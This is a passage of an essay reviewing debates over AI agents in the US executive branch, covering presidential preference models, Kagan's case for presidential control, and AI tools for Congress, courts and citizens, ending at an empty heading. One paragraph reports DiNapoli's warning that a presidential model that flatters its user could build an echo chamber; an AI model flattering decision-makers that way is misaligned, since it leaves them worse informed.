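In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) worry about replacing officials with AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks on a computer. They concede that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch, and they do not want to keep it out of government. But they expect four losses if agents take over officials' work without new safeguards.

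One argument for this view is that AI agents would refuse fewer orders than human officials do. An official who refuses to break the law has legal protection against punishment, and one who obeys may face prosecution under the next president. Officials' consciences and friends can also give them reasons to refuse. An AI agent doesn't risk losing a job or going to prison, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimise it for obedience unless the law requires otherwise, for example by mandating law-following AI, which would refuse illegal instructions. A company might build some refusals into its own model, but as Rozenshtein points out about Llama, it cannot stop the government from using a model that anyone can download.

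They also expect fewer leaks. Congress and the public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. An agent built to protect government secrets would not call a journalist, so officials might give it their most controversial work. Software does need people to maintain it, and a single administrator can copy a large number of files. Edward Snowden, whose 2013 leak they also cite, had that kind of access. Still, a leak is less likely if five people know about an operation instead of 500.

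AI would give courts less time to intervene. A judge can stop an illegal programme before it does much harm only if it is still under way when the judge hears of it. AI agents could finish in minutes what now takes months, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards, which is harder to win from the federal government. The government can already act faster than the courts without AI, as it did when it fired the probationary employees, but AI would make such cases more common.

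Finally, AI could make it harder to tell who did something. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that hacks a rival politician without revealing that it belongs to the government. Governments already try to hide their hacking, so AI probably adds less here than elsewhere.

Each of these losses would worsen the others. Suppose a president wants to audit the taxes of several thousand political opponents. Today many tax officials would have to take part, and one who refused might tell a reporter, whose story would give the targets grounds to sue. If a handful of people could use AI agents to select and open the audits, each target would see only an ordinary letter. A court could still stop the audits, but it might never hear a case.

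### Why Congress would gain less

Congress and the courts can use AI too, but O'Keefe and colleagues think the technology itself favours central control, which would help the president most. Today the most valuable resource in the economy is human skill, which is spread across millions of people and hard to commandeer. Data centres and trained models are much easier to control from one place. An institution that can act as a unit is in the best position to use them, and the Constitution puts one person in charge of the executive branch.

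Proponents of this view borrow a description of Congress as "a 'they' not an 'it'". Suppose the president and every member of Congress get equally good AI assistants on the same morning. The president can sign an executive order that afternoon. The 535 members can write better bills faster, but drafting was rarely what held a bill back. They still have to agree on one, and many of them belong to the president's party and don't want to restrain him.

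The executive branch also has more work to automate, because it runs the programmes that Congress only authorises and funds. This is a good reason to expect more AI in the executive branch, but a weaker reason to expect more presidential power, since some uses, such as answering questions about national park opening hours, don't help a president defy Congress.

### Whether information moving up matters more than orders moving down

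Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, accepts in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026) that AI could concentrate power in the presidency, but he thinks Rozenshtein has picked the wrong use of it. He thinks the big change would come much more from bringing information up to one model in the Oval Office that helps the president decide than from sending copies of the president's preferences down to every agency.

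DiNapoli imagines a central interface for the president, connected to separate agents that each draw on classified and unclassified data. One agent might cover defence and another the Treasury, so that if one produced a false claim, it would not necessarily spread to the others. John F. Kennedy could have consulted such a system during the Cuban missile crisis, after hearing from his advisers. DiNapoli considers presidential use of AI inevitable because company executives and the president's own subordinates already use it to make decisions, and a president who didn't would fall behind them.

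In the wetlands case, DiNapoli's president could ask which EPA rules were slowing down pipelines and get an answer within minutes, without waiting for an agency briefing. But Truman complained that presidents give orders and nothing happens, and better information doesn't make anyone carry out an order. A president would get the most control by using both kinds of model, one to find the obstacle and the other to remove it.

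DiNapoli's version would be harder to regulate. Most current limits on federal use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president doesn't legally have to follow. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance, and the Presidential Records Act would probably cover some of the model's records. Congress could also refuse to fund the model unless it kept its prompts, outputs and logs. The president must make some decisions himself, such as whether to sign a bill. DiNapoli also warns that a model that flatters its user could create an echo chamber at the top of government, which might leave the president worse informed than before.

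### Whether anyone could build it, and what deliberation is for

Goldsmith doubts that a machine could learn what a president wants, and he tested the idea on a real decision. In September 2025, during the administration's campaign of strikes near Venezuela, US forces attacked a boat, and a military commander then ordered a second strike. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein, a scholar of the presidency, thought Trump would have approved it because he likes to look tough, though he also likes to avoid bad publicity. If Rozenshtein can't reconcile his prediction with what Trump said afterwards, a model trained on the same speeches might not do better.

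Rozenshtein replied that AI would be least useful for such prominent decisions, because the people around the president already spend their time working out what he wants. He said it would help most in obscure parts of the bureaucracy where nobody is doing this. This is a reasonable answer, but presidents talk most about prominent issues, so a preference model would have the least to learn from where Rozenshtein expects it to be most useful.

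Goldsmith also asked what would happen to deliberation. Officials argue with one another partly to bring out facts that the president doesn't know. An EPA scientist might point out that the small wetlands hold back floodwater above a town full of the president's supporters. The president would probably want to know this, but training a model on his speeches wouldn't reveal it. Rozenshtein said it was an empirical question whether the executive branch needs human deliberation, and warned against assuming that people do something AI can't copy. He may be right about reasoning in general, but good advice sometimes has to change the president's mind, and a model that only predicts his existing preferences isn't designed to do that.

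A sensible president might therefore want some models to learn from trusted experts instead, such as a hand-picked secretary of defence. Goldsmith suggested this could lead to many "oracles" at different levels of government. Rozenshtein agreed, and said the president would still have more control than today. That is probably true if the president chooses the experts, but the arrangement looks more like ordinary delegation than an executive branch with one mind.

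Rozenshtein said AI only has to follow the president more faithfully than the officials it replaces, an argument that also helps Schneier and Sanders. Goldsmith's last doubt was whether the US government is competent enough to build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that it probably couldn't on the scale he had described, but said it could start with self-contained decisions such as asylum claims. He would be content if people saw AI as the next advance after the telegraph, which let Lincoln send orders to his generals from Washington. He said even a 10% more powerful executive would be a very big deal.

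This claim is much smaller than the lecture's "structural transformation of the presidency", and more believable. The White House would only need to be able to move a threshold in the asylum model, whereas the wetlands model would need information about the president's views on wetlands.

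## The view that elected leaders should be able to carry out their programmes

Some people would say that a stronger presidency, which Rozenshtein describes as a danger, would fix a problem with government. They think elections exist so that voters can change what the government does, and that an election has failed if it changes only who leads it. O'Keefe and colleagues are critics of automated government, but they accept part of this view, writing that there would be "significant benefits" to helping a president carry out his agenda.

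Suppose a president promised looser limits on fireworks in every speech and won. Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission dislike the plan and spend three years on the draft. The people who voted for it get nothing before the next campaign, and a few dozen officials have in effect outvoted them. The officials may sincerely believe that strict limits prevent hand injuries, but the losing candidate believed this too and told voters so. On this view, officials owe the public their work and their honest advice, but they shouldn't override the election result. An AI system that drafted the rule in a week would, on the same view, only give voters what they had already chosen.

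Supporters can also argue that if an AI system delivers the president's instructions to every port unchanged, voters know whom to blame for any resulting injuries, because he can't say that the bureaucracy botched his policy. They can add that a single system would treat like cases alike, so two importers with identical crates would get the same answer in Houston and Newark.

This view depends on a belief about what officials are for. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell in Programmable Mutter, considers someone who thinks a bureaucracy's duty is to carry out the leader's programme. If that person also expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to arrive soon, AGI will look like a godsend. Someone who thinks officials also have a duty to the laws Congress has passed will first want to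 know whether the programme is legal.

### What the builders say

Tanner Jones makes this argument as part of a sales pitch for Vulcan Technologies, the start-up he co-founded, whose software Virginia has used to review its regulations. In Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations*, he complained that red tape or subversion stops "bold leaders elected with popular mandates" from carrying out their agendas, and that consultancies and law firms charge hundreds of billions of dollars a year for implementation work. He wants elected officials to use AI to get around "delays and consultants and lawyers and red tape and unelected bureaucrats".

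Jones did not name a leader whom officials had thwarted. He attributed the growth of regulation more to incentives than to disobedience. Legislators pass statutes that require new rules, he said, and agencies want a bigger rulebook so that they can ask for more staff and money. He called this "not malicious". His complaint about cost is easier to check, at least for his own firm. He said Vulcan underbid the consultancy Deloitte by a factor of ten, and Reason's *Virginia Is Using AI To Identify Illegal and Redundant Regulations* says the three-month pilot cost $150,000.

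Jones told Reason that the "tool is neutral: it's an administrative lawyer in a box", meaning that it finds the law behind a regulation and works out whether that law still authorises the regulation. He also told Route Fifty that the tool can help an elected official "whatever your policy goal is". Serving officials with any policy goal is a different kind of neutrality, and it does not make the tool's output neutral, just as a law firm that accepts every client still writes briefs that favour each one.

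The best example for Jones's side is a small one. Suppose a statute sets a fine of $200, but the agency charges $300 because it is relying on a repealed rule. If it fined 10,000 people, it would collect $1 million more than the legislature had authorised. Software that caught the mistake would make the agency charge everyone the lawful amount. It is hard to see why anyone would object, whichever party was in power.

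People who want government to do more can make a similar case. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that governments became less able to get things done during the internet era and that AI will have to help reverse the decline. Luukas Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, hopes AI agents can issue building permits in minutes instead of months. His examples in ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State* include New York's slow approvals for pavement cafés. Faster permits would appeal as much to a mayor who promised more housing as to a governor who promised fewer rules. But Ilves thinks reform needs experienced civil servants working alongside outsiders who know AI, whereas Jones talks about bypassing civil servants.

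Leaders who want to cut rules often achieve little. The newsletter From Poverty to Progress, which advocates using AI to repeal about 1% of regulations a month, notes that President Trump ordered agencies in his first term to remove two regulations for each new one. By one count, federal regulatory restrictions still rose by about 0.8% between 2016 and 2020. The newsletter attributes this mostly to the work involved, since officials must research, justify and defend every repeal. That explanation supports using AI to do the work, but it does not show that officials were defying voters. The newsletter also reports that Idaho cut its administrative code from 736 chapters to 381 with employees reviewing the rules by hand, so a determined governor can make large cuts without AI.

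### A Democrat's defence of presidential control

Elena Kagan's *Presidential Administration* (2001) is the best-known argument that presidential control makes government more accountable. Kagan, a Democrat who is now a Supreme Court justice, was defending a Democratic president, Bill Clinton, and had worked on domestic policy in his White House. The legal scholar Richard Pierce (2026) describes the article as support for Clinton's "highly personal and overtly political approach."

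Clinton faced a hostile Congress for most of his presidency, so he used the agencies to pursue his policies on health care, welfare, tobacco and guns. He sent agency heads formal directives, his staff reviewed important draft rules, and he announced the results as his own. Ronald Reagan had used White House review mainly to weaken or delay regulation. Kagan argued that Clinton had shown it could also push cautious agencies into regulating more.

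She gave two reasons why this made government more accountable. The first was that people can see what a president does. She called bureaucracy "the ultimate black box of government", and thought voters could judge its decisions more easily if a president openly took responsibility for them. The second was that the whole country votes for the president, whereas nobody votes for career officials, and members of congressional committees often represent narrow interests.

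Kagan also argued that presidents make agencies more effective because they can set priorities across all of them. More than a dozen agencies had some part in energy policy, for example, and none had much reason to compare the risks it regulated with those that other agencies handled. She also thought that agencies left to themselves tended to lose the ability to do new things, which she called "energy", a word she borrowed from Alexander Hamilton.

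Unlike supporters of the unitary executive theory, Kagan accepted that Congress has broad power to protect agencies from presidential control. She argued only that if Congress gives a power to the head of an ordinary executive agency and says nothing more, courts should usually assume that the president may direct how that official uses it. Strauss, another scholar of administrative law, contrasts this with the view that the president is only an overseer unless a statute says otherwise.

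A presidential preference model would bring far more decisions into line with what an elected president wants, but Kagan's argument supports this only if the public can see the president's influence. She criticised Reagan's secrecy because a president whose involvement is hidden has more freedom to favour narrow interests. A White House that kept the model's instructions secret would have the same freedom. If it published them, the public would learn more than it usually does about a phone call from a White House aide to an agency, and automation could make responsibility clearer than Clinton did.

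Kagan also assumed that presidents would never control everything. She wrote that no president could supervise so much regulation, and that Congress, interest groups, courts and agency staff would go on competing for influence. She conceded that her conclusion would be less sound if these limits failed. AI could weaken some of them, which makes it attractive to a president who wants to get his way. Her article supports giving presidents more influence than they had in 2001, but it gives little support to the idea of an executive branch that never argues with them.

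*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that automation makes responsibility clearer. When a system carries out continuing work on its own, each decision depends partly on many earlier choices about goals, data and design, and the person who approves the result sees only the end of that process. If the commission's model cleared a defective batch of rockets, the president could blame the contractor, and the contractor could blame the data.

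Supporters can answer that human bureaucracies spread blame just as widely, and that voters hold presidents responsible anyway. This is a fair answer for a disaster that makes the news, but it is less helpful to an importer whose container of sparklers the model wrongly rejects, since few people will change their vote over one shipment.

### How much an election can decide

The winner of an election learns less about what voters want than talk of mandates suggests. Suppose five voters are choosing between a president and a rival, the two candidates disagree about fireworks, wetlands and asylum, and each voter supports the candidate they agree with on more issues.

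| Voter | Fireworks | Wetlands | Asylum | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | President | President | Rival | President |
| Ben | President | Rival | President | President |
| Cal | Rival | President | President | President |
| Dee | Rival | Rival | Rival | Rival |
| Eli | Rival | Rival | Rival | Rival |

A president can win by three votes to two even though, on each issue, three of the five voters disagree with him. Political theorists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. Real elections aren't usually this extreme, but the example shows that support for a candidate need not mean support for any particular policy. A preference model would make the problem worse, because it would settle thousands of questions that never came up in the campaign, such as how to manage seasonal wetlands.

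Kagan largely conceded this point. She cited the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that presidential claims to a mandate are usually empty, and she wrote that election results rarely prove support for even a candidate's most important positions. But she argued that presidents keep paying attention to voters after they win. In their first term they want to be re-elected, and in their second they want to achieve things, help a chosen successor and leave a good legacy. She also argued that presidents should be compared with the other people who might decide, such as civil servants and interest groups, whose connection to national opinion is weaker.

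If someone has to decide about the wetlands, an elected president's guess has a democratic legitimacy that a staff scientist's preference lacks. But Kagan's argument about incentives works best for decisions that the public notices, and she acknowledged that most individual regulations have little effect on a president's popularity. A model that made thousands of obscure decisions would therefore operate mostly where those incentives are weakest.

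A model trained on old speeches would also reflect the president's past views rather than what voters think now. Its developers could train it on opinion polls as well, but it would then be predicting what the public wants rather than applying the president's wishes. Polls wouldn't settle the matter anyway, because most people have probably never thought about seasonal wetlands.

Voters can also give two leaders competing mandates. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, while Trump, a Republican, remained president. They say voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy". In the poll they cite, AI and data centres weighed heavily in the choices of more than half of voters, but lawmakers cannot infer from this which policy to adopt.

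A defender of presidential control could reply that the president won a four-year term and keeps his powers until it ends. Kagan went further, arguing that divided government makes presidential energy more valuable because Congress and the president so often block each other. This is convincing if the deadlock comes from habit or party tactics, but less so if voters elected an opposition Congress to restrain the president. Kagan cited research suggesting that only a small fraction of voters split their ballots between the parties for this purpose, though perhaps enough to decide an election. That research does not show what voters mean when they change Congress halfway through a president's term.

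### Laws passed by earlier majorities

A president who does what his own voters want may still override what other voters chose. The Congress that passed a safety statute also won elections, and its law stays in force until a later Congress changes it. An agency lawyer who tells the president that the statute forbids his fireworks plan is defending that earlier democratic decision. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) warns that presidential control can sideline both the laws Congress has passed and agency experts' knowledge of subjects such as air pollution.

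Kagan thought presidents were more likely than cautious agencies to stretch the meaning of a statute. Courts had struck down Clinton's regulation on tobacco and his order barring federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, both for going beyond the law. She proposed that when a president directs a decision that Congress gave to an agency head, courts should review it as they would review the agency head's own decision.

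*Loper Bright* has since strengthened that safeguard by ending judges' deference to agencies. But *Slaughter* weakened another safeguard in Kagan's argument. She excluded independent commissions from her rule about presidential direction, so Congress could give a decision to one of them if it wanted to limit the president's influence over it. Now that the president can probably fire most commissioners at will, Congress is much less able to do this.

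Supporters of automated enactment can reply that many regulations do not carry out a specific command from an earlier majority. From Poverty to Progress explains that Congress requires some rules and leaves others to an agency's discretion, and that an agency may repeal discretionary rules if it still meets its legal duties and justifies the change. To raise a firecracker powder limit that Congress had specifically required, the president would need a new statute. But if Congress had only told the commission to keep fireworks reasonably safe, voters' preferences could legitimately influence the limit the commission set.

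AI could help officials tell these cases apart, and Vulcan says this is much of what its software does. A president could use it to follow old statutes more carefully. But a president who wanted to cut regulation could use it to list the rules that Congress did not specifically require and then try to repeal them, even though some may prevent many injuries.

### Whether a more capable government would be a better one

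Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, hopes AI could help agencies get more done without making them harder to oversee. He argues that American government is caught in a "capability-accountability trap". Agencies need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but it makes their work hard for Congress, courts and the public to understand. Overseers respond by requiring more records and procedures, which slow agencies down and eventually make government harder to follow. He cites a recent case in which officials took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to change one number in an air pollution standard.

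Caputo uses "scrutability" to mean how easily outsiders can understand what government does, including who is responsible for a decision and the reasons for it. He thinks *Slaughter* makes it easier to tell who is responsible, because it concentrates responsibility in the president. But a voter who knows that the president loosened the fireworks limits still doesn't know whether the injury estimates were sound. Caputo hopes AI could help by explaining technical material and identifying the assumptions that matter most. Judges could then test an agency's reasoning instead of just checking that it had kept the right paperwork.

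Caputo's shorter essay, "AGI's Bureaucratic Future", argues that bureaucracy will probably survive powerful AI and may even grow with it, according to the economist James Broughel's *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026). Caputo defines bureaucracy as society's system for "perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale", and expects AI to improve all four.

Broughel objects that Caputo considers what agencies can do but not what their officials want. Officials may reach a decision for reasons that never appear in the public record, then prepare a public explanation for it. If their incentives stay the same, AI could make their justifications look better without improving their decisions. Suppose commission staff loosened the fireworks limits because an importer had powerful friends. A model could still write 200 well-organised pages justifying the change on grounds of consumer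 choice and answering every significant comment.

Broughel worries about the comments too. Writing a detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so the effort was a sign that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. Now anyone can produce a polished comment with little effort. Suppose a hand surgeon spends 40 hours analysing fireworks injuries, but her comment arrives alongside 5,000 others that look just as expert. The commission's staff can't tell which to trust, so they give them all less weight, and next time she doesn't bother. Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay enough to keep the good ones on sale.

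Agencies could lose useful public comments. Broughel cites a Government Accountability Office survey of 52 federal programme offices, almost all of which said comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their rules. He also cites an investigation by New York's attorney general, which found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated, even though generative AI could not yet write them.

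In a note accompanying the reply, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks AI might help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly. This would make it riskier for an agency to give a false justification if the record contained evidence against it, but would help much less if the real reason was a private conversation with an importer.

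A president who gets bad results can lose votes, so people who favour elected control might say that elections already supply the missing incentive. But a president can announce a new rule this month, while its effect on injuries may take years to show up. AI could speed up the announcements without making the results appear sooner. Broughel wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes. For example, the commission could publish how many injuries it expected under the looser limits, then have someone outside the agency count the actual injuries two years later.

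## The view that the same tools can strengthen legislatures, courts and citizens

Others besides the fireworks president could use AI. Congress could use it to write the powder limits into a statute, a judge could use it to check the commission's injury estimates, and an importer could use it to appeal when inspectors turn away a shipment. People who hold this view agree that AI makes its users more powerful, but they don't think the executive has to be the main user. Schneier and Sanders hold this view, though they also warn about automated bureaucracies.

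### How a detailed statute limits a president

Vague wording in a statute moves power from legislators to mostly unelected officials. If a statute only tells the commission to keep fireworks reasonably safe, the president's appointees decide the details. They have almost nothing left to decide if it caps every firecracker at 50 milligrams of powder. In *Democracy on Mars 4*, the blogger tantum makes a similar contrast between two traffic laws. Police can apply a 55 mph limit consistently, but the limit is the same in rain and darkness. A ban on "reckless motoring" covers every danger, but police and judges have to decide what it means.

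Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect Congress to write more laws that are precise. They think its reasons to do so are growing, because members who distrust the president prefer to leave him little discretion, and Congress now faces such a president more often. By their count, one party controlled the presidency and both houses in 27 of 34 Congresses from 1900 to 1970, but in only eight of 28 since then. The Supreme Court has also given Congress a reason to be precise, since agencies can no longer count on judges to accept their readings of vague statutes.

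Congress has often lacked the staff to write such laws. An interviewer for The UnPopulist said it increasingly can't write its own bills or check the executive without help from the lobbyists it is supposed to regulate. Sanders and Schneier cite research that found the US state legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. They think one AI tool could help a legislator's office about as much as several extra staff, at far lower cost. It could draft a section on crop machinery and another on street lighting, then check that a long bill uses the same terms throughout. They recall that in 2015 more than seven million Americans nearly lost their health coverage because of four badly chosen words in the Affordable Care Act.

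Even if AI makes detailed laws easier to draft, not every legislator will want them. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that members have strong political reasons to stay vague and let an agency make the hard choices. Lobbyists can also use AI to hide loopholes in long bills. And a president can veto a statute that limits his power, so a Congress controlled by the other party would probably have to attach those limits to something he wants, such as money for border agents.

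### What the study of complex laws measured

Sanders and Schneier argue that divided government creates demand for detail. They cite *Power in Text*, by the political scientist Shaffer (2020), which found that significant federal laws were 65% more complex when the president's party did not control both houses of Congress. Shaffer's measure of complexity, however, was narrower than detail.

Shaffer wanted to measure how many government bodies a law involves and how often it involves them in the same decision. He trained software to find the names of agencies, officials and congressional committees in nearly all laws passed from 1993 to 2014, apart from commemorative and spending laws. He counted a tie between two bodies whenever they appeared in the same section, because a section of a federal statute is supposed to contain a single proposition. A law's score is the average number of ties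 per body.

Suppose a fireworks statute has two sections. The first names the commission and the Treasury, and the second names the commission, the Treasury and a Senate committee. The commission and the Treasury appear together twice, and each appears with the committee once. So the commission and the Treasury have three ties each and the committee has two. The statute's score is the average, about 2.7.

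A higher score probably means less freedom for the president. If the commission has to consult the Treasury and report to senators, it will move more slowly and more people will hear what it is doing. But if Congress added a third section that set exact limits for 200 kinds of firework and named only the commission, the score wouldn't change. AI makes this sort of detail easy to produce, but the 65% figure doesn't show that Congress wants more of it. Shaffer cites more relevant evidence from VanSickle-Ward, who found in 2014 that lawmakers wrote more specific laws on important issues under divided government.

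Shaffer's result also applies only to the laws he counted as important, the 18% mentioned in the summary of the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress's work. For the others he found no clear difference between divided and unified government. The 65% is a simple comparison of averages, though the gap was still more than 50% after he allowed for policy area, the sponsor's ideology and several other factors. There were only a few periods of unified government in those 22 years, so something else about them could explain part of the gap.

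An earlier study, *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law* (2016), shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Farhang and Yaver read about 24,000 pages of major laws passed between 1947 and 2008 and found that Congress split responsibility for carrying out a law among more bodies when the president belonged to the other party.

Neither study rules out a less strategic explanation, that laws become complicated simply because more people have to agree to them and each wants something added. According to The Loop's *Complex laws are the price of inclusive democracy*, the European Commission writes more complex proposals when the European Parliament can amend and veto them.

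Shaffer's explanation for the ordinary laws lends some support to Sanders and Schneier. He argues that complex arrangements take a lot of work to design, so legislators design them only when their constituents care about the issue. If AI reduced that work, Congress might start to restrain the president in hundreds of minor laws as well. But part of the work is asking agencies and interest groups what they would accept, and faster drafting wouldn't reduce that part.

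### A water-meter law and a tool for amendments

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to write a law that stopped the municipal water department, part of the city's executive, from charging owners to replace stolen water meters. Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT* reports that his constituents had asked him to end the charges. In a 289-character request, he specified that the bill should come from the legislature and not the executive. Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* says he had an answer in 15 seconds.

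Several committees checked the bill, all 36 councillors voted for it, and the mayor signed it, according to Silicon UK and Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). Rosário did not tell his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it until after it took effect in November. In an Associated Press report carried by The Independent, he said he believed they would never have voted on it if they had known.

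The press reported that Rosário had not changed a word of ChatGPT's draft. According to a Porto Alegre City Council record, GPT-3.5 produced eight articles and a justification, which went into the council's electronic file unaltered. But the heading of the bill itself, Rosário's *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (2023), describes a single new article, 20-A, in a 1987 law on water and sewage, so somebody probably reworked the draft to fit the existing law.

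The ordinance benefited residents, and it gave Rosário a law and publicity for very little work. The water department lost a source of money. This shifted a small amount of power from an executive to a legislature. But drafting is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, since one sentence is enough to ban one charge. Rosário also needed 35 other people to agree with him, and they did because few people want to pay for a stolen meter.

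The French case is less clear. Schneier and Sanders (2025) report in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that within a year of the Brazilian law, the French government had produced an AI model to help Parliament consider amendments. Such a tool could help a member who has 300 amendments to vote on and no time to read them. But the executive built it, and ministers usually want Parliament to get through the amendments quickly and pass the government's bill.

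Whoever controls the summaries could also influence the votes. If an amendment required a minister to publish inspection results, and the summary called it a "change to reporting arrangements", members might reject it without realising they had voted against making the results public. Schneier and Sanders don't say who used the model most or whether it changed any votes, so their account isn't good evidence that AI strengthened the legislature. Parliament would more clearly benefit if its own staff ran the model and checked the summaries.

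### What American legislators do with AI

Legislators mostly use AI for modest tasks. Sanders and Schneier report that the US House Clerk's office began using AI in 2024 to speed up cost estimates and work out how new bills would affect existing law. *How Federal AI Adoption Can Benefit Taxpayers*, by the advocacy group Digital Liberty, reports that House offices have used ChatGPT for first drafts of speeches, testimony and questions to witnesses. Schneier and Sanders write that by the end of 2024, one in five state legislative staff said they used AI, and another two in five were considering it.

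These figures show how many people use the tools but not what a legislature gains from them. Saving an aide an hour on a routine speech doesn't by itself weaken the president, but it might if the aide uses the hour to find that the commission gave two committees different injury figures. A useful study would count how often legislative staff found such contradictions with and without AI, and check whether the agency changed anything as a result.

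Legislators may also be buying the same software as the officials they oversee. FiscalNote sells PolicyNote, which tracks bills and executive actions, helps draft legislation and predicts which bills will pass. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that the company claims to have clients in all three branches of the federal government. If a senator and the White House both see a forecast that a bill has a 70% chance of passing, the senator is better informed but may have no new advantage over the White House.

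Congress could gain more from a tool it used to check the agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Use AI to Identify Unnecessary Regulations* proposes that Congress have its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, use AI to find regulations that are outdated or conflict with statutes. Vulcan's software does similar work for executives, but a president who uses such software can choose which conflicts to mention. With its own list, Congress could see the ones the president left out. But the foundation mainly wants fewer regulations, so a president who shared that aim might welcome the list.

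### Help for judges

Judges have started using AI without waiting for a common system. Schneier and Sanders mention a Colombian judge who used it to help with a ruling in 2023 and the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, which used ChatGPT in 2025 to interpret what counts as common knowledge. Neither use did much to limit an executive. AI would do more to limit one if it helped a judge understand the evidence behind a government decision.

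Executive officials usually know far more about that evidence than judges do. In Executive Functions' *The Most Dangerous Branch*, a former White House official described the executive's "massive knowledge advantage" and noted that courts act only after the fact. Suppose the commission predicts that looser limits will cause 40 extra injuries a year, but the prediction assumes that children will never handle the fireworks, which is mentioned only in an appendix. A judge with a good AI model could find the assumption in minutes and ask the commission's lawyer to defend it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether courts would still have a reason to defer to the executive if AI gave judges comparable expertise.

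But judges can also misuse the tools. Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how the Senate Judiciary Committee rebuked two federal district judges who had issued and then withdrawn inaccurate orders that law clerks and interns had drafted with AI. An order that stops a presidential programme but is full of errors is easy to appeal, and it gives the president a reason to tell voters that the courts can't be trusted.

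### Help for citizens

Many people never challenge an official decision because they can't afford a lawyer. In an extract from *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders hope AI could lower the cost of legal help, although in 2025 they thought the models weren't ready for lawyers' detailed, high-stakes work. Models have improved since then, and even an imperfect one could explain a refusal letter and help someone fill in the appeal form before the deadline.

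People can win appeals only as fast as someone can decide them. Suppose an agency sends out 100,000 refusals a year, 2% of the recipients appeal, and its judges can hear 5,000 cases a year. The judges can hear all 2,000 appeals. If AI raised the appeal rate to 20%, there would be 20,000 appeals, and one year's cases would take four years to hear. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology predicts that judges would respond to such a flood by taking longer or by delegating more to assistants, which could make their decisions worse.

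The appeals might still restrain the agency. Officials who expect 20,000 appeals have more reason to get the first decision right than officials who expect 2,000, at least if losing has consequences for the agency. But if the agency keeps the money until the hearing, it could benefit from a four-year queue.

Citizens could also use AI to read proposed rules. A surgeon with one free evening could ask a model which parts of a 1,000-page fireworks rule deal with hand injuries, and comment on those. A voter could have a model compare all of a senator's promises with his votes. These uses give people information but not power, because the surgeon still needs the commission to take her comment seriously and the voter has to wait for an election.

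Some tools collect citizens' views. Schneier and Sanders mention Make.org, which runs large online consultations on subjects such as European defence, and Comhairle, a tool for public deliberation that the Scottish Parliament helps fund. In Japan, the legislator Takahiro Anno and his party, Team Mirai, build AI applications to talk with voters. Schneier and Sanders describe the purpose of these projects but don't report any law that changed because of one. The people who run a consultation choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers, so a government could use one to learn how to win support for a policy it had already chosen.

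### What decentralising power would require

Schneier and Sanders propose that AI should "decentralize rather than concentrate power" in all these uses. They want it to help individuals act, not to automate the decisions of a central authority. For example, they are comfortable with independent judges choosing their own models, but would worry if one large company's product became standard in every court, because a bias in that product could affect thousands of rulings.

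Supporters of this view think the important choice for legislatures is whose wishes the AI carries out. Members who use it to turn the party leadership's instructions into bills give away their own power. But a member depends less on leaders and lobbyists if she uses a tool that only she controls to turn her principles into legal language.

If this principle let every member of Congress write a 300-page bill without help, members might find it harder to agree on one. Decentralising power inside Congress could then leave more power with the president, the opposite of what Schneier and Sanders want. Congress already has a small version of this problem. Tech Policy Press' *Could Congress Leverage AI to Help Restore Faith in US Democracy?* says that the 441 voting and non-voting members of the House each manage their own data, and that reformers have been trying to coordinate them. Members probably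 need independent tools for deciding what they want and shared ones for questioning the executive.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that keeping the balance between the branches of government may require "differential acceleration", which means improving the AI available to Congress, and especially to the courts, faster than it would otherwise improve. Rozenshtein would expand the AI expertise of the Congressional Research Service, give judges training and access to court-appointed experts, and bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technology.

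The case for Congress adopting AI quickly is that it starts behind the executive. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, cites Marci Harris of the POPVOX Foundation, who argued in 2019 that Congress was losing its ability to act as the executive's equal partly because it was late to adopt technology. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* points out that people who work on AI policy tend to assume technical expertise belongs in the executive. If a committee has ten staff to oversee an agency with 1,000 analysts, and AI doubles what everyone can do, the agency still has a hundred times the committee's capacity.

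The committee may not need to match the agency, though, because finding one false number in a report takes far less work than writing the report. Ten people with good tools and access to the data could seriously challenge an agency. The difficulty is getting access, because the agency holds the data. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore ask whether the government's AI systems could send updates to congressional committees automatically, and whether other AI systems could audit them without revealing secrets.

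### Whether Congress would use the power

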